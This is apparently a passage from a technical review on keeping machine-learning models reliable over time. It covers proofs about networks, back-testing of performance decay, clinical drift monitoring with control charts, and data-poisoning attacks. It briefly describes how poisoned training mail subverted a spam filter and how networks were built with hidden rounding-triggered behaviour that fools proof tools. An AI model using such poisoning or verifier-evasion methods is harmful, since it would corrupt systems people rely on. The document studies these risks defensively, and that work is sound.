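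Zhao and colleagues apply the same theorem whether a car gets a new version of its model or takes its existing version to a new city. Their figures of 19 million and 170 million extra miles therefore apply equally to a car with a locked model that moves to a new city. To be consistent, an assessor who demands new evidence after every update should also demand it after a comparable change in conditions.

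### Why a proof can outlast a failure rate

Some claims about a locked model remain true however the incoming cases change. A typical proof about a neural network has the form "for every input x in region R, the output f(x) has property Q". For example, R might contain every image made by slightly altering the brightness of one X-ray, and Q might be that the diagnosis stays the same. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual method. A program calculates a range that contains all the network's outputs for inputs in R. If every value in the range has property Q, the proof is finished. If the range is too wide to tell, the program splits the problem into smaller cases and tries again.

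Distribution shift can't make such a claim false, because the claim doesn't depend on P_t, the distribution of cases. A measured failure rate is an average over P_t, so it can change whenever P_t does. The proof may still become less useful. If a hospital buys a new scanner, the share of its images that fall inside proved regions might drop from 90 to 60 per cent, leaving the other 40 per cent with no guarantee. And if a new guideline changes the correct diagnosis, the proof still holds, but it now guarantees that the model will consistently give the wrong one.

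A proof about a model doesn't automatically carry over when its parameters change, because the same claim may be false of the new function. Ugare and colleagues report that existing programs for complete proofs had to start again after even a slight change. Their tool reuses the way the old proof split the problem, which made new proofs 2.4 times faster on average for image classifiers and 3.8 times faster for aircraft collision-avoidance networks, but it still has to recalculate the output ranges. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) found that even for a fixed network, reusing parts of one proof in another sometimes saves no time. An owner can avoid some of this repetition by certifying a range of safe parameter values in advance, using the method in *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025),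 but its guarantee is an average over the old cases and so depends on P_t.

Proofs about locked models usually assume that the network calculates with perfect precision, as Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) point out in *No Soundness in the Real World*. Real computers round, so the order of operations can change the result. With one common number format and rounding down, a computer gets 0 for 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 if it works from left to right, but 1 if it does the subtraction first. Hardware that does many calculations in parallel may vary the order from run to run. Szász and colleagues built networks with hidden behaviour triggered by such differences, and every proof program they tested gave wrong results for them. They designed the networks to cause this failure, so the result doesn't show how often rounding causes trouble by accident. It does mean that an owner who relies on a proof should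 control the software and hardware as well as the parameters.

### Replaying an incident

If a model misses a tumour, investigators will want to run the same version on the same scan. With a locked model, they need an archived copy, the original input, the settings, and anything else the system consulted. Rounding may still change the output slightly, which matters most when a score was close to the cut-off. Once they find the fault, they can run that version on earlier scans to look for other affected patients.

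If a model changes continuously, the version that missed the tumour may have existed for only a few minutes. The owner can recover it only if they saved every state of the model, or a starting state and every later change in order. This is practical for a small model. Ten million parameters at four bytes each take 40 megabytes, so saving 1,000 states a day takes 40 gigabytes, or about 15 terabytes a year. A model with ten billion parameters would need a thousand times as much.

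The owner could instead keep the training cases and repeat the updates when necessary. That usually takes less storage, but it means holding patients' data for longer. Small rounding differences can also build up over thousands of updates, so that the reconstructed model differs from the one that made the mistake. Finding other affected patients is also slower, because investigators must match each patient to the version in use at the time.

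For robots that revise their own learning, *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) recommends recording which checks ran on which version of each component, and marking a check as out of date when a component it depends on changes. The components include hardware, since a new gripper can make a robot's old behaviour unsafe, and restoring old software won't fix that. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) also calls for linking each change that later versions inherit to checks of the safeguards it affects. Marking outdated checks is just as useful for locked models. In the breast-screening case described earlier, the model's tests would have been marked as out of date as soon as the mammography software changed.

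## Measuring how fast a locked model gets worse

Marking a test as out of date warns an owner that conditions have changed, but it doesn't show how much worse the model now performs. Before locking a model, an owner with several years of records can estimate how quickly it would get worse by training versions of it only on the records available at various past dates, then testing each version on later records. Forecasters call this a back-test. The resulting estimate can replace the assumption, used in the earlier comparison of locking and adapting, that a locked model's error rate rises by one percentage point a year.

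### How to run a back-test

1. Divide the records into periods of equal length, such as years. Each period needs enough cases to give a steady score. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, quote a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 cases of the rarer outcome. If 6.5 per cent of patients develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that means roughly 1,500 to 3,000 patients per period.
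2. Pick several past dates and train one version of the model for each, using only data from before that date. The same rule applies to choosing the model's settings. Agarwal and Nenkova (2021), in *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks*, found that choosing them on data from the test year can exaggerate the benefit of retraining.
3. Keep some cases from each training period out of the training, to measure how well the version does on cases from its own time. Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, keep back 30 per cent.
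4. Test every version on every later period. Put the scores in a table with a row for each training date and a column for each test date.
5. Average the scores that have the same time lag between training and testing.

If M(i, j) is the score on period j of the version trained up to period i, the last step gives

F(ℓ) = average over i of M(i, i + ℓ).

F(0) is the score on the held-back cases from the end of training, and F(3) is the score three periods later. The decay curve plots F(ℓ) against ℓ. Holzinger and Colletti call it a "forgetting curve", although a locked model keeps everything it learned.

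The owner also has to decide how much history to train each version on. Holzinger and Colletti train on everything up to the chosen date, as many owners would, but this gives their later versions more data as well as newer data. Agarwal and Nenkova train each version on one period of the same size, so a difference between versions can't come from the amount of data.

They ran this kind of test on tweets from 2014 to 2019. The task was to find the names of people, places and organisations. The score, F1, combines the share of real names that a model finds with the share of its finds that are real names, and 100 is perfect. These are the results for a model built on GloVe, a set of numerical word representations released in 2014:

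| Trained on | Tested on 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 55.2 | 56.2 | 55.1 | 51.1 | 54.1 |
| 2015 | | 57.1 | 54.0 | 53.1 | 54.6 |
| 2016 | | | 59.4 | 57.8 | 59.5 |
| 2017 | | | | 57.8 | 60.4 |
| 2018 | | | | | 63.0 |

The average scores at lags of one to five years are 58.5, 57.1, 55.9, 52.8 and 54.1. The one-year average is 4.4 points higher than the five-year average mainly because it includes newer versions, which were better from the start. The 2014 version, the only one old enough to have a five-year score, lost 1.1 points between the first year and the fifth.

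An owner can remove this distortion by subtracting each version's own one-year score before averaging. The average changes are then −0.3, −1.4, −3.3 and −1.1 points. Agarwal and Nenkova average all ten changes and report a loss of 1.3 points, which is not statistically significant.

### Why one later test period cannot show decay

A newer model can outscore an old one even if the old one has not got worse, so testing all five versions on 2019 alone would not measure decay. On 2019 data, the 2014 version scores 54.1 and the 2018 version scores 63.0. But the 2014 version scored only 55.2 when it was a year old, so it has lost 1.1 points since then, and most of the nine-point gap comes from the 2018 version's newer training data. Agarwal and Nenkova report that most earlier studies of language models used a single final test period in this way, so those studies could show that retraining helped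 but not that the old models had decayed.

Testing one version only at the start and once later is also risky, because either period may be unusual. Twitter raised its character limit in late 2017, so tweets from 2018 are longer and contain more names. Agarwal and Nenkova also tested RoBERTa, a stronger language model pretrained on a large body of text. They tested four versions of it on tweets from both 2018 and 2019, and all four scored nearly 10 points higher on the 2019 tweets. The versions had not changed, so the 2019 tweets must have been easier.

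The training date can mislead in the same way. Holzinger and Colletti trained 21 models to tell male from female pupils in American school portraits taken between 1905 and 2013. The versions trained up to 1944 lost 12 to 21 points of accuracy on later years, depending on the type of model. Most of those trained up to 1978 did better on later years than on 1978. Portraits from 1978 were evidently hard to classify, perhaps because so many young men had long hair. An owner who back-tested only from that year would have concluded that these models become more accurate over time.

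A model built on a pre-trained language model can also contain information from after its supposed training date. RoBERTa's training text overlaps every year in the tweet test, so the "2014" version had also learned from later text. Agarwal and Nenkova think the overlap mattered little, partly because GloVe, whose text came from before the test years, showed no significant decline on the tweets either. The problem is harder to dismiss with a language model released this year, because it may have learned from text about every period in the back-test.

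### How common decay is, and what shape it takes

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, simulated 20,000 deployments to find out how ordinary models perform as they get older. Their 32 datasets came from four industries. The models predicted the next day's temperature or humidity in Basel, patients' waiting times at four outpatient clinics, departure delays at 15 American airports, or the next day's price of 11 shares. On each dataset they tested a linear regression, a small neural network and two methods that combine many decision trees.

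In each simulation they trained a model on the year of data before a randomly chosen date, then tested it a random number of days later. They measured the relative error,

E_rel = MSE(t₀ + dT) / MSE(t₀),

where MSE is the average squared difference between prediction and outcome, t₀ is the training date and dT is the model's age. A value of 1 means no change, and 2 means that the error has doubled.

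The study reports that performance got worse in 91 per cent of the 128 combinations of model and dataset, but it doesn't state how large a rise in error counted as worse. Elsewhere it stops treating a model as accurate once its error has doubled, but it doesn't say whether the 91 per cent figure uses that threshold. The figure is therefore evidence that decline is common, but not that it is usually serious.

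How much a doubling of squared error matters depends on how well the model predicted at first. The models in the study initially explained 70 to 90 per cent of the variation in the outcome. If the amount of variation stays the same, doubling the squared error reduces the share explained from 90 to 80 per cent for a model at the top of that range, and from 70 to 40 per cent for one at the bottom.

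The patterns of decline are more useful for planning. Some models got worse gradually, at a steady rate or slower. Others performed well for a long time and then failed quickly. On weather data, a neural network was accurate for about a year before its error rose sharply, while a linear regression trained and tested on the same data stayed accurate for several years. For some combinations of model and dataset, the median error stayed fairly low but the gap between the better and worse simulations widened, so an owner who tracked only the median would have missed the growing risk of a bad result.

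Errors also rose and fell with the seasons, even for some airport and clinic data with no visible yearly cycle. An owner who tests such a model only at 12 and 24 months could miss a failure at six months. A neural network trained on only three months of weather data had higher error peaks than one trained on a full year.

A locked model's expected error changes only when its cases change, so if the error grows, something in the data must have changed. Vela and colleagues conclude instead that ageing is separate from drift in the data, partly because two models can age very differently on the same dataset. That difference shows that the choice of model matters. They excluded datasets where the outcome changed abruptly, but the relation between inputs and outcome can shift without such a change. The exclusion also means that their results describe fairly stable conditions.

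### Why ranking can hold while the risks go wrong

A single error figure combines ranking and calibration, which medical researchers usually measure separately. AUROC measures whether the model ranks patients correctly. Van Calster and colleagues describe two older cases in which calibration failed but ranking did not.

Davis and colleagues used 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals to build several models that predict acute kidney injury, then tested them on patients admitted up to 2012. The models' AUROC stayed at about 0.75. But the rate of injury fell from 7.7 to 6.2 per cent over the period, and every model increasingly overestimated the risk.

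EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery, increasingly overestimated them. Across 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, the death rate fell from 4.1 to 2.8 per cent while the average predicted rate rose from 5.6 to 7.6 per cent, so the overestimate grew from a factor of 1.4 to 2.7. The model's AUROC varied between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline. Patients became older and more of them had recently had a heart attack, which raised their scores. Meanwhile, anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare improved, which may have led surgeons to take on riskier patients.

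AUROC can stay nearly the same despite this because it depends only on how a model ranks patients. Suppose better surgery halves every patient's odds of dying. Patients with predicted risks of 2, 10 and 40 per cent now have true risks of about 1, 5 and 25 per cent. The ranking hasn't changed, so AUROC should barely move, but every prediction is too high. If a hospital reserves intensive-care beds for patients with a predicted risk above 8 per cent, it will now reserve them for some patients whose true risk is about 5 per cent.

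When a condition becomes more or less common, the effect is similar, as in the earlier flu example. One reason *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* gives for using AUROC is that incidence doesn't affect it. This also makes AUROC a poor way to detect deterioration for an owner whose decisions depend on the predicted risk itself.

Recent evidence from live systems mostly fits the older pattern. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four clinical models in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, while nobody changed the models or their decision thresholds. The study reports AUROC and the calibration slope, which is ideally 1 and falls below 1 when predictions are too extreme. At a slope of 0.71, two patients whose predicted odds differ tenfold have real odds that differ only about fivefold.

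| What the model predicts | AUROC: before use, first 6 months, later | Calibration slope: before use, first 6 months, later |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| Diagnosis from laboratory data | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| Bad outcome, from scans | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

In the first six months, the slope of the first two models fell too much to be explained by chance, while their AUROC hardly changed. The scan model was the exception, with the largest fall in AUROC of the four models and the smallest fall in slope. A back-test should therefore record both slope and AUROC.

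Four models in one organisation are too few to establish a general rate of decay. Part of the early decline may also come from the move into live use rather than age. Kopanitsa found that falling calibration was associated more with missing and late inputs than with changes in the patients. A back-test on tidy historical records would miss this problem, because it includes data that a live system might not have received in time.

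Some published measures of decay are harder to interpret. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* examines a score used throughout US veterans' healthcare, with baselines in 2016 and 2019. The share of all patients whom the score correctly flagged as high-risk fell from 1.8 to 1.4 per cent. This share would also fall if fewer patients had the outcome, so the drop alone doesn't show how much worse the score became.

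### Why some tasks decay faster than others

A model's ranking of cases tends to fail when something disturbs the particular inputs it relies on, because some cases then move up or down relative to others. Halamka and Cerrato, in *Lessons Learned from Misaligned Algorithms*, describe a re-test by the news site STAT and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, using records of intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital. The AUROC of a sepsis model trained on data from 2008 to 2010 fell from 0.73 to below 0.60, not far above chance, by the end of 2015.

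Halamka and Cerrato blame the decline on the hospital's switch to new diagnosis codes in 2015 and its acquisition of other hospitals. The one acquisition they name happened in 2019, too late to explain the decline. The first errors also seem to have appeared before the new codes, so part of the decline remains unexplained.

Nigam Shah of Stanford would like locked models to come with a stated yearly rate of decay and a date for retraining. That would suit a model that declines steadily, but would work badly for one that loses much of its accuracy in the month when a hospital changes its codes.

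Decay can be much faster when somebody is trying to cause it. Malware (harmful software) writers can often test a new file against the current detector and change it until it gets through. In *Counteracting Concept Drift by Learning with Future Malware Predictions* (2024), Bošanský, Hospodková and colleagues trained detectors on four weeks of files at a time, from those the antivirus company Avast received in the second half of 2019. They set each detector to raise about one false alarm per 1,000 clean files.

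Newly trained detectors generally caught more than 95 per cent of malware. By October, those trained in July and early August caught only 60 to 75 per cent. The decline wasn't steady, and in one week at the end of November even the old detectors caught more than 80 per cent. These figures are dated, but attackers still have an incentive to get past whatever detector is in use.

A locked model can get worse on one language task while the same type of model gets better on another. Agarwal and Nenkova trained RoBERTa to sort *New York Times* articles by section, using the earliest three years of a dataset that ran from 1987 to 2004. Its F1 score was 84.2 on the next three years and 78.2 on the last three. When they trained it on product reviews from 2001 to 2003 to recognise negative ones, its score rose from 69.9 to 73.9 by 2016–2018. The subjects covered in a newspaper section change with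 events, while the words people use to complain about a product presumably change less.

Pre-training also slowed the decline. A model that started with random word representations, and so learned only from its training tweets, fell from a score of 21.8 to 10.1 on the name-finding task between 2015 and 2019. The version that started with pre-trained GloVe representations lost about one point over the same years.

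In Holzinger and Colletti's 2026 study, performance decayed most slowly on the task of sorting scientific papers from 2000 to 2025 into seven subjects. Of 20 text classifiers, 18 lost between 2.5 and 3.7 points of AUROC (on a scale of 100) on later years, and the other two lost 6.5 and 7.3. Holzinger and Colletti attribute the slow decay to pre-trained representations that already captured a paper's topic. Many of the classifiers used representations from RoBERTa, which dates from 2019, so a version supposedly trained in 2005 relied on a model that didn't exist yet. The small losses may therefore understate how much the older versions would have decayed without RoBERTa.

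When a model's starting score is nearly perfect, a loss of two or three points can more than double its ranking errors. One classifier's AUROC fell from 97.9 to 95.2, which means the share of positive-negative pairs it ranked in the wrong order rose from 2.1 to 4.8 per cent.

### Slow decay and good performance

Holzinger and Colletti find that, on portraits and product reviews, the models that score best at first often decay fastest. They suggest that these models rely on details specific to their period, such as hairstyles, and advise owners to consider how long a model must last before its next retraining. This advice is sound, but choosing the model that decays slowest would be a mistake.

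On the portraits, a large convolutional network, a type designed to pick out small visual patterns, lost 13.7 points of accuracy on later years, while a small, simple network lost 7.1. The convolutional network was still more accurate on those years, averaging 79.0 per cent against 62.3. Guessing would score about 50 per cent, so the simple network started with a smaller margin over guessing. It lost 37 per cent of that margin, while the convolutional network lost 32 per cent of its own.

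The product reviews give a similar result. The steadiest model's squared error in predicting star ratings rose by 0.043, compared with 0.116 for one of the most accurate models. But the steadiest model still had the higher error on later reviews, at 0.849 against 0.797. Holzinger and Colletti find that the curves for portraits eventually cross, but only after gaps so long that every model does little better than guessing.

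An owner who plans to replace a model every three years should therefore give more weight to the candidates' scores at three years old, F(3), than to how far each score has fallen. The owner should consider the worst three-year score in the table as carefully as the average, because the average covers many training dates. The owner will lock one model on one date, and can't know whether it will perform like the 1944 model or the 1978 model.

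## Noticing decline when correct answers arrive late

A back-test shows how quickly similar models have decayed, but the one in service may do better or worse, so its owner has to monitor it. Al-Horani and Tadesse (2026), in *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems*, claim that models can degrade silently if nobody monitors them, which is narrower than the common complaint that locked models get worse silently. How soon the owner notices a decline depends on what they measure and when the measurements arrive.

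An owner can watch the model's inputs, such as patients' ages or the share of blood tests that are missing, and its outputs, such as the share of patients it flags as high-risk. Both are available the same day. Measuring errors takes longer because somebody has to find out the correct answer. For the four clinical models that Kopanitsa followed, this took one to three days for deterioration on the ward, three to 14 days for sepsis and two to eight weeks for a diagnosis. Many owners therefore rely on changes in the inputs, although *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes these as only weakly correlated with losses in performance.

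### What inputs and outputs can reveal

A large change in the inputs can be harmless or even helpful. In one test in *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a model used 1994 US census data to predict whether people's incomes were high or low. It learned only from men's records but was 9.5 points more accurate on women, whose incomes were easier to classify.

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, used algebra to construct changes that could do no harm. The last layer of a typical image classifier computes Wh + b, where h is a list of numbers that represents the image inside the network, and W and b are fixed parameters. If a change δ satisfies Wδ = 0, then

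W(h + δ) + b = Wh + b,

and the output stays the same. They made six such changes to the internal representations of chest X-rays in two classifiers. A monitor that watched the representations raised an alarm for all six, while one that watched the outputs raised none.

They also altered the images themselves in 30 ways, such as blurring or rotating them. The representation monitor raised an alarm in 97 per cent of these tests and the output monitor in 52 per cent. Output signals better predicted how much the Brier score (the average squared gap between predicted probability and outcome) would worsen. But a representation signal best predicted the loss of AUROC, so neither monitor can replace the other. Both classifiers also fell short of the study's minimum standard on the unaltered images. The results show how an alarm can mislead, but not how often that happens in a hospital.

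Concept drift causes the opposite problem. A locked model computes a fixed function, so the distribution of its outputs depends only on the distribution of its inputs. If the correct answers change and the inputs don't, the inputs and outputs will both look normal. Suppose 6 per cent of patients have diabetes and a model catches 90 per cent of them. A new guideline lowers the blood-sugar threshold, which adds another 2 per cent of patients, and the model misses all of these. Its sensitivity, the share of true cases it catches, immediately falls from 0.90 to about 0.68. A monitor without the correct answers cannot detect this. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) offers a method with a mathematical guarantee, but it has to make assumptions about how the data change, and in this example the owner would do better to check for new guidelines.

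Some simple input checks are still useful. Kopanitsa linked measures such as missing and late data to falling calibration. These measures explained an additional 21 to 28 per cent of the variation in performance, compared with 5 to 7 per cent for changes in the patients. In the acute-care models, missing data increased most for inputs such as recent vital signs and laboratory results that had not come back when the model ran. These are only associations, but counting missing inputs takes little work, and a hospital may be able to repair the data feed without changing the model.

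### How many confirmed cases it takes

Suppose an owner wants to know whether a model's sensitivity has fallen from 0.90 to 0.85. The owner accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall. The number of confirmed positive cases needed is

n = [(1.645 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) / (0.90 − 0.85)]² ≈ 252.3,

which rounds up to 253. The figures 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on a bell curve that correspond to the 5 and 80 per cent. The owner collects 253 confirmed cases and raises an alarm if the model caught fewer than 220 of them.

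If 2 per cent of patients have the condition, the owner needs about 12,650 labelled patients to find 253 positives. At 100 patients a day, that takes just over four months, plus the wait for the last correct answers to arrive. Over that period, the model misses about 13 more cases than it would have at its old sensitivity.

Detecting a fall to 0.80 would take only 69 positives, or about five weeks. But detecting the smaller fall in a group that makes up a tenth of patients would take three and a half years.

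Overall accuracy can hide a fall in sensitivity when the condition is rare, even though every patient counts towards it. If 2 per cent of patients have the condition, a fall in sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.85 lowers accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point. With 1,280 labelled cases, *When to Trust a PFN* treats a fall in accuracy as distinguishable from chance only if it exceeds about 4.8 points.

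The labels must also cover patients the model cleared. If a hospital runs confirmatory tests only on flagged patients, it won't find the cases the model missed, and its estimate of sensitivity will be too high however many labels it collects.

### Control charts

With a fixed sample, the owner has to wait for the whole batch. A control chart, a tool from industrial quality control, updates after every result. One common type is the CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. For the same screening model, it could work like this:

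1. Start with a score of 0.
2. For each confirmed positive case, add 7 points if the model missed it and subtract 1 if the model caught it.
3. If the score falls below 0, set it back to 0, so that a long good run can't hide a later decline.
4. Raise an alarm when the score reaches a chosen threshold, such as 50.

The score after case t is S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + w_t), where w_t is the points for that case. The points reflect how strongly each result suggests that sensitivity has fallen. A miss is 1.5 times as likely at a sensitivity of 0.85 as at 0.90 (0.15/0.10), and a catch is 0.94 times as likely (0.85/0.90). The logarithms of these ratios are 0.405 and −0.057, a ratio of roughly 7 to −1, so a miss scores 7 points and a catch scores −1. The points average −0.2 per case at a sensitivity of 0.90, so the score keeps returning to 0, but they average +0.2 at 0.85, so the score climbs.

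The threshold sets the balance between false alarms and delay. These are the averages for a clinic with two positive cases a day, starting from a score of 0:

| Alarm threshold | Time between false alarms at 0.90 | Time to detect a fall to 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 6 months | 43 days |
| 50 | 2.3 years | 88 days |
| 70 | 8.7 years | 136 days |

Each 20 points added to the threshold makes false alarms four or five times rarer and adds about a month and a half to the delay. A clinic with one model might accept a false alarm every six months. A hospital with 40 such models would get more than 80 a year at the same threshold, and its staff might start to ignore them. Raising the threshold to 70 would reduce that to about five a year.

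A control chart helps most when a model fails badly. If sensitivity dropped to 0.50, the chart with a threshold of 50 would raise an alarm after about nine days on average, while the fixed sample would still take four months to collect.

*Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis* (Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, 2026) tested a CUSUM chart on AI for breast screening. The chart detected a sudden change of 1.5 standard deviations in an average of five days, with 293 days between false alarms. It tracked the share of negative results, which can be calculated without knowing the correct answers. That explains much of the speed, but the share can also change because cancer has become more or less common among the women screened. The change was also fairly large. If 90 per cent of results are normally negative and the clinic screens 40 women a day, 1.5 standard deviations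 is about seven percentage points.

Prathapan, a research fellow at the FDA, presented a tool in 2025 that works out this trade-off for the owner. It sets a chart's parameters from an acceptable false-alarm rate and estimates the delay. The test in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also lets the owner choose how much extra error to tolerate, so that declines too small to matter don't trigger it.

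Fixed limits are simpler but can be slow to detect decline. Al-Horani and Tadesse propose a review when AUROC falls by more than 5 per cent or the calibration slope moves by more than 20 per cent. Applied to Kopanitsa's average figures, those limits would have flagged three of the four models, but none in the first six months.

### When acting on a warning changes the outcome

When people act on a model's predictions, the outcomes recorded later can make an accurate model look wrong. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients leaving hospital as having a 40 per cent risk of returning within 30 days and gives the other 900 a 5 per cent risk, and that these risks are accurate. Nurses then call the flagged patients and prevent half of their returns. Only 20 come back instead of 40, so the model seems to have overestimated their risk by a factor of two. Its measured sensitivity also falls, from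 47 per cent (40 of 85 returns) to 31 per cent (20 of 65), because the nurses prevented returns that it had correctly predicted.

Treatment can also hide a real decline. If the flagged patients' true risk rose to 80 per cent and the calls still halved it, 40 per cent would return, as the model predicted.

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, warn that ignoring this effect can increase false alarms. Looking only at untreated patients isn't enough, because most of them had low predicted risks and provide little evidence about how the model performs at high risks. The researchers developed a CUSUM for this situation, with alarm limits that change over time, and used simulations to study how too much trust in a model may delay detection of its decline. If doctors treat every patient the model flags, no untreated high-risk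 patients remain for comparison.

A hospital could withhold the calls from a random sample of flagged patients and compare the results, but some of those patients would be readmitted when a call could have prevented it. It could instead use patients whom the nurses failed to reach and adjust for how they differ from those who were reached. That works only if the hospital has recorded the differences that matter, such as whether a patient lives alone. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) points out that monitoring can also aim to limit how many people are exposed to a faulty model, not only to estimate performance accurately. A hospital that wants to limit exposure might accept a rougher estimate if it led to a faster alarm.

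### Whether organisations are looking

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 79 per cent of American hospitals using predictive AI in 2024 did some evaluation or monitoring after putting it into use. Another 18 per cent answered "don't know", and about 3 per cent said they did none. Only 58 per cent evaluated or monitored all or most of their models. The answers were self-reported, and only 51 per cent of the hospitals surveyed replied. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) gives a monitoring rate of 58.1 per cent from the same survey, apparently because it counts only hospitals that monitored all or most models.

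The survey doesn't show what hospitals mean by monitoring. Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025), in *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, interviewed 21 experts, many of them at academic medical centres, and found no well-resourced, structured maintenance plan for AI. One informatics chief recalled first aiming to check each model once a year, because the alternative was no checks at all. Another participant described a laboratory system that produced wrong results for six months until a researcher happened to notice that the data made no sense. The researchers recruited partly through personal contacts, so the interviews can't show how common such failures are, but they suggest that some hospitals in the 79 per cent may be doing very little monitoring.

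The interviewees knew that models decay. Owens and colleagues blame the lack of monitoring partly on incentives, since institutions are rewarded for adopting new tools and may avoid liability for harm they never detected. They also found that several professions handle each model but none is clearly responsible for maintaining it. In the hospital survey, 74 per cent named more than one body as accountable for evaluation, which could mean careful oversight or that each body expects another to do the work. Rotalinti and colleagues say that new regulatory guidance makes the manufacturer primarily responsible. But the manufacturer can't monitor a model alone, because the hospital usually holds the patient records that show whether a prediction was right.

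Manufacturers don't always plan for monitoring either. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models*, a 2025 review, cites a finding by Dolin and colleagues that about 9 per cent of FDA-approved healthcare AI models came with plans for monitoring after deployment. In radiology, most deployed systems still lack robust performance monitoring, according to Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026).

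Monitoring services are beginning to appear. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, simulated one at two NHS trusts by running old chest X-rays through two commercial AI products. At the first trust, the service flagged 78 of 898 images as unusual, and 90 per cent of those had real quality problems, such as a badly positioned patient. It also used CUSUM charts to track how often each product reported each finding, adjusted for age and sex. The charts raised four alarms, but some may have been false, because there were many charts and each had about a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. Without correct answers, nobody could tell whether either product had become less accurate.

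The service also recorded how often human readers accepted the AI's findings. At the second trust, acceptance rose over ten sessions. The readers may have learned when to rely on the AI, or they may have stopped checking it carefully. If they were checking less carefully, a hospital that uses disagreement between its doctors and the AI as an early sign of error would get fewer warnings when it needed them.

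The researchers couldn't analyse the second trust's input and output data because the platform kept them for only 30 days. If a diagnosis takes eight weeks to confirm, a platform with the same limit would delete the prediction before the correct answer arrived. An owner should therefore keep predictions for at least as long as the slowest answers take to arrive.

### Monitoring a model that also changes

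An adaptive model needs the same monitoring, but its owner has less time to react. If the clinic with two positive cases a day replaces its model every month, it gets about 60 confirmed positives per version. That gives it roughly a one-in-three chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.85. If answers take eight weeks to arrive, the clinic will have replaced the second version before it can finish assessing the first.

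Changes in an adaptive model's outputs are also harder to interpret. If a locked model suddenly flags twice as many patients, its inputs must have changed. With an adaptive model, the cause could be the inputs, the latest update or both. A frozen copy can separate these causes, as it did for errors, but the owner must then maintain two models.

Successful treatment can also lead an adaptive model that learns from outcomes to underestimate risk. In the readmission example, only 20 per cent of flagged patients returned after nurses called them, so the model would treat its higher estimate of their risk as an error and lower it. If nurses then stopped calling those patients, the return rate would rise back to 40 per cent, and the hospital would not find out for at least 30 days.

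## Checking whether an attacker can teach the model

The nurses who prevented readmissions misled the learning model by accident, but an attacker might do it deliberately. Supplying data chosen to make a model behave worse is called poisoning.

The clinic in the earlier example keeps its fever cut-off 0.64 °C above the average reading. If pranksters heat their foreheads so that one reading in ten is 42 °C, the average rises from 36.96 to 37.46 °C and the cut-off from 37.6 to 38.1 °C. The clinic then misses 23 per cent of real fevers instead of 2 per cent. If the cut-off were locked at 37.6 °C, the pranksters would be flagged as feverish, but nobody else's result would change.

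An attacker can still trick a locked model, for example by altering an image slightly so that the model misreads it. But each altered input affects only its own result, so the attacker has to tamper with every input they want the model to get wrong. If the model learns from its inputs, an attacker can change how it handles other people's inputs by submitting their own.

### Spam filters and Tay

Spam filters were an early target because they learn from mail that anyone can send. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, a filter that learns which words are typical of spam. By controlling 1 per cent of the training messages, they made it block so much legitimate mail that it was useless. They could also make it block a particular message the victim was expecting.

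The attack messages really were spam and were correctly labelled, so a reviewer who checked only the labels would have found nothing wrong. One proposed defence was to measure, before training on a message, how much it would reduce the filter's accuracy. This caught the messages that did general damage, but not those aimed at one future email.

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the best-known case but weaker evidence about learning. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within about a day, after it posted racist and other offensive messages. In *Learning from Tay's introduction*, Peter Lee of Microsoft (2016) blamed a coordinated attack by some users on a specific vulnerability, which the company had overlooked despite testing Tay under various conditions.

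Lee didn't say what the vulnerability was or whether the attack changed Tay's parameters. Press reports at the time described users telling Tay to repeat their words, which requires no learning, so a locked chatbot with the same function could have posted the same messages. The incident therefore doesn't show how much of the harm came from learning, but it does show that people may attack a public system within hours, in ways that testing may not anticipate.

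### Attacks on test-time adaptation

Experiments on test-time adaptation provide better measurements. Many of these methods adjust the model using averages over a batch of inputs, so one user's image can affect the result for another's. *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) first demonstrated this danger, using standard sets of photographs degraded by effects such as noise, blur and fog.

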